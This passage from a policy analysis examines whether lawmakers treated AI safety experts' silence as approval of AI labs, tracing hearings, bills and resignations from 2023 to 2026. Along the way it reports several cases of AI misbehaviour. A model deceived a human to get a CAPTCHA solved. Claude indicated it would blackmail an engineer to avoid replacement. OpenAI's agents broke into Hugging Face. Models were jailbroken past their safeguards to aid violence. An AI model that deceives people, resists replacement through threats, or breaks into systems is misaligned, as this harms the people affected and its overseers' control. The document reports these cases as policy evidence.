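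In 2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws without replacing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea. According to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), the Trump administration and leading Republicans were still pressing for a pause on state rules when SB 53 became law. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, also supported a federal moratorium, though he had signed one of the main state laws.

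The reasons politicians gave for opposing regulation had little to do with whether safety experts were satisfied. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would "set the U.S. behind China in the race to lead AI innovation", and JD Vance said it would "entrench the tech incumbents", in remarks quoted by MIRI. The White House's AI Action Plan called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Soares and Kraus chose these quotations to illustrate their own arguments, so other politicians may have given different reasons.

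Cruz knew that safety groups existed. In April 2025, Kraus reports, he accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched the Biden administration's views on race and gender. A senator who distrusts safety groups this much would be unlikely to trust a lab because they were silent about it, and might even support a lab they objected to for that reason.

Vance's remark suggests a different way officials might confuse safety experts with labs. Officials who think safety rules are a scheme by big AI companies to keep out smaller rivals may assume that the experts who want those rules work for the companies. Soares thinks politicians understood SB 1047 roughly this way. A lab's public support for a safety bill could strengthen that impression, and experts would then need to show that they are independent of the labs as well as say what they think of them.

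By October 2026, the backlash to Anthropic's draft bill had shown officials that labs and safety groups could disagree about federal law. But an office that received the draft before it leaked could easily have assumed it reflected what safety experts wanted. Only the offices' notes and emails would show whether any office assumed this.

### Model releases

The California papers discuss several released models, but mainly to show what AI can do. In the SB 53 analysis, staff described a test in which GPT-4 pretended to be a person with poor eyesight so that a human would solve a CAPTCHA for it. They also described an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Both examples came from the labs' own published reports. The staff didn't discuss whether outside experts had objected to either release.

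Lofgren made a more direct argument about releases in her letter to Wiener, citing a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, on models whose weights anyone can download. (Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves.) After taking public comments and examining the risks, the agency advised the government not to restrict such models for now, but to keep monitoring them. Lofgren relied on the agency's assessment of the evidence and didn't say that experts had failed to object.

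These documents are a weak test because they are about bills. A better test would cover hearings held soon after major releases, letters from legislators to labs, and reports by the government institutes that test models. Researchers could search these sources for phrases such as "no concerns were raised" and check whose concerns the officials meant. They would also need to record how often officials mentioned experts, since an official who ignores both criticism and silence isn't treating silence as approval.

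California's SB 53 requires labs to publish a report with each major release, but experts' silence about these reports is hard to interpret. A lab may publish its report on the same day as the model, so outside experts often have no chance to object beforehand. It can also remove trade secrets and security details. Labs send summaries of their risk assessments for models used only inside the company to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law keeps these assessments from the public. Officials there may know about a danger that outside critics can't see, so a lack of complaints about it shouldn't reassure them.

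The law lets the public report serious safety incidents to the same office. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. An expert's report could therefore go unread, and an official who later consulted only the reviewed reports would not see it.

The EU's AI Act lets a scientific panel of experts formally alert regulators to a model that may pose risks across society, even if the model falls below the usual thresholds. If the panel examined a model and issued no alert, officials would have better reason to feel reassured than if a few well-known researchers hadn't posted about it.

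### Reasons that stay off paper

Politicians choose which reasons to make public. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called SB 1047 "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed". Politico suggested that she might have another motive, because Wiener could run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. KQED reported that she denied her opposition had anything to do with elections. Nobody can tell from her public statements whether it did. Nor could anyone tell from a legislator's public remarks about innovation whether experts' silence had privately reassured them.

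Officials are especially unlikely to cite silence as a reason in print. A legislator who wrote that no safety expert had objected to a framework would invite objections, and would look careless if a critic had already published one. Saying the same thing in a conversation or a short internal note is much safer. The absence of such claims from public documents is therefore evidence that officials don't openly argue from silence, but only weak evidence that silence doesn't influence them.

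A staffer's memo telling a senator that safety experts are comfortable is the kind of document that would show whether policymakers read silence as approval. Congressional offices rarely publish such advice, though Lofgren and Eshoo attached a memo from their committee's staff to their letter. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so researchers can't use it to obtain these memos.

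## What officials did when experts spoke out

Researchers can rarely read staffers' memos, but they can watch how officials react when experts object in public. If officials had been reading silence as approval, objections should change what officials say about the labs, not only how much they talk about AI.

Even when an official's opinion changes after a warning, the cause is hard to identify because other events usually happen around the same time. A researcher may resign in the same month as a hacking incident and the release of a powerful new model, and an official who then turns against a lab could be reacting to any of these or to the press coverage. Most warnings also concern the whole industry rather than one company's framework.

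### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading labs signed it too, so it wasn't an objection to the labs, and an official might even have thought better of companies that admitted the danger.

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held hearings two weeks before the statement and eight weeks after it. At the first, its chair, Richard Blumenthal, quoted an old remark of Sam Altman's about superhuman AI threatening humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. At the second, Blumenthal told Bengio, Dario Amodei and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that their testimony covered "potentially even human extinction", and added that many other experts had mentioned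 the same threat. He had clearly noticed the experts, and his view of what AI might do had changed.

His subcommittee's opinion of the labs changed much less, because it was already low. At the May hearing Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, had asked "Why don't we just let people sue you?", according to the Office of Sen. Hawley's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing*. In June Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that Meta appeared to have released its LLaMA model without "any meaningful risk assessment", according to his office's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*. If anything, Blumenthal sounded a little warmer in July, when he praised the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had just made at the White House. But he called them only a start and still wanted licences and independent testing.

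Some experts had also called for a pause. Blumenthal knew this and didn't mistake them for supporters of the labs, but he said of a pause, "I don't think it's gonna happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush.

A bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and putting safeguards around it, but Congress barely followed up, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

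### Departures, letters and a roundtable, 2024 to early 2026

Several researchers left OpenAI in 2024 and criticised it. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job had included forecasting the future of AI. He says in his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely.

Some officials responded by asking about employees who were still quiet. In July 2024 five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Sam Altman, asking whether OpenAI would honour its safety commitments and stop enforcing agreements that barred former staff from criticising it. That September Senator Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from former OpenAI insiders, including the researcher William Saunders and the board member Helen Toner. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI employees who report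 dangers.

These senators suspected that experts were not free to speak, rather than reading their silence as approval. But reporters had exposed OpenAI's exit agreements before the letter and the bill, so neither shows how senators had interpreted the silence before those reports. When ARI and its allies wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026, they still listed whistleblower protections among the measures that deserved Congress's attention.

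In *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, Representative Brad Sherman's office accuses AI companies of spending heavily to convince people that AI is benign while doing "very little" research to prevent harm. Sherman wrote the bill in consultation with Nate Soares, one of the labs' harshest critics. It would fund federal research on AI systems that might develop goals of their own. An office that consults such a critic is unlikely to think the labs' critics approve of them, but few offices do this.

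At the April 2026 roundtable where Rep. Dave Min warned of a revolution, members of a House Oversight subcommittee asked outsiders whether AI companies were good actors, according to Min's office. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". These members would have had less reason to ask if they had taken experts' silence as an answer.

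The answers varied. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said "I don't think it's going to kill us" but wanted the government to seriously fund safety research. Spencer Overton, a law professor, told members that constituents were looking to them, not to companies, for protection.

Members of Congress sometimes ask questions to put an answer on the record, so their questions may not reflect real uncertainty. Many at the table were also worried about Anthropic's recent announcement of Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Not everyone was worried about the labs. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI firms.

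In the same month, members of the House Homeland Security Committee watched a demonstration of AI models manipulated to ignore their safeguards. They saw how such models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing, and said afterwards that this had made regulation feel more urgent, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary", but still described the companies as partners with whom Congress should work.

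### Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face investigation

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 attracted far more attention than earlier departures. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported a broader reaction in Congress than after previous warnings from lab staff, including from lawmakers who don't often join debates about governing AI. Hinton and others had been saying similar things for years. If members of Congress needed a viral post to hear the message, many of them probably weren't following experts closely enough to notice their silence.

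Hawley used the warnings most directly. According to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), he sent Altman a letter that week opening an investigation into how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and wrote in it that three Anthropic researchers had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Only Evan Hubinger seems to have given that number. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) attributes it only to him, while Coxon had said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Like Sanders in August, Hawley attributed more to experts than they had said.

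Reporters disagreed about what prompted the investigation. Axios cited OpenAI's report on the breach, published in late August, while the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* cited Coxon's warning. The letter mentions both. Outside critics had asked for an investigation about six weeks earlier, in Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, and Hawley may have been waiting for OpenAI's findings. He complained that OpenAI had redacted important details and that the outside investigators had seen too little, so he treated a company's silence as bad news, as one should according to the disclosure models.

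The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass AI safety legislation, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reported that by 17 September OpenAI had also announced six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. A senator who called for new rules that month might have been responding to OpenAI's lobbying, to the incidents, or to Coxon, who had just left Anthropic to criticise OpenAI.

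Comparing what senators said before and after the warnings helps a little:

| Senator | Earlier position | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley | Asked in 2023 why people couldn't sue AI companies | Called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and asked who is liable when AI goes rogue |
| Richard Blumenthal | Wanted licences and independent testing in 2023 | Wrote with Hawley that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" |
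| Bernie Sanders | Told the labs in August 2026 to stop developing AI | Proposed a ban on superintelligence |
| Brian Schatz | Questioned OpenAI about its safety commitments in 2024 | Called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off legislation |
| Ted Cruz | Said in 2025 that regulation would set the US behind China | Spoke of a bill to regulate AI's "catastrophic risks" |

Hawley, Blumenthal, Sanders and Schatz had all been pressing the labs before Coxon resigned, so the warnings can't have been what convinced them that something was wrong. Cruz did change position. Sources told Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill he was negotiating with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, LaCasse reports. But Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Cruz may therefore have begun to change position before Coxon said anything, and nothing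 suggests he ever thought safety experts were content.

In a letter to congressional leaders, Hawley and Blumenthal explained what had changed their minds, or at least what they thought should change their colleagues'. They wrote that rogue AI agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). None of the officials quoted in these reports said they had been surprised to learn that safety experts disapproved of the labs.

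### Asking the experts

After the resignation, several officials asked experts to speak to them. Sanders arranged a private briefing on 16 September for senators of both parties, with Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Sanders was already convinced, so the briefing mainly shows what he thought his colleagues hadn't heard. Two weeks later, Kokotajlo testified to Hawley's subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other towards superintelligence.

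New York's City Council went further and brought AI labs and their critics to the same hearing. Its speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify on a package of AI bills and asked Coxon to appear, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). At the hearing on 5 October, former insiders warned that people could lose control of AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how large the risk was, according to Gioino's *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (2026). On Goldberg's view, council members in this kind of setting could presume that Coxon accepted any company claim he didn't challenge.

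### What Congress did, and didn't do

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) reported that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Other senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A senator who believed that experts had already vouched for those steps would have little reason to propose such a power.

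Critics complained within a day of Coxon's post that Congress had heard the warnings and done nothing. Common Dreams quoted JB Branch of Public Citizen, who asked "Why isn't Congress listening?", and Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise, who noted that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for four months and was giving priority to a bill on college sports. A day was far too soon to judge, and Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing within the month, but later events supported the complaint. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune bill the following week. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Cruz said the two parties hadn't agreed on a text, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold,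 2026).

Senate leaders could hardly have thought that safety groups approved of the labs. The letter that ARI published on 16 September had told them that the labs "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and the House was about to leave for a six-week recess before the election. Louder objections from experts would not have removed the reasons Congress failed to act.

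In November, after Axios reported that many lab employees privately doubted their strongest models were safe to release, more senators demanded action. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that Mark Kelly wanted independent examiners inside the companies "now". Schatz said the alarm was "nearly universal", which went further than the Axios report, though he may also have had the year's other warnings in mind. He still seems to have counted many silent employees as worried, not satisfied.

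### Officials who discount the warnings

Other officials heard the warnings and didn't believe them. The senior Democrat on one House committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The member also thought it would be "a waste" for their staff to spend time learning a lot about AI if a special committee could do it instead. An office with that attitude is unlikely to track which experts have commented on which framework.

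President Trump was suspicious of the labs' motives. In a September post he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending so much money, rather than for safety. It's harder to call Coxon's resignation marketing, since he gave up his equity to speak, but an official could still dismiss him as a former employee quarreling with his old company.

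Even a sympathetic official can fail to distinguish labs from their critics. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat who wanted Congress to act, told Solender that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". A month later, safety groups attacked Anthropic's draft bill as too weak.

If officials discount insiders' warnings, a warning may not change their opinions of the labs, even if they had taken other experts' silence as approval. One senator might have ignored the experts all along, while another counted the silent ones as supporters and dismissed Coxon as an exception. To tell them apart, a researcher would want to see how they reacted when an academic with no stake in any lab criticised one company's framework, preferably in a week without other AI news.
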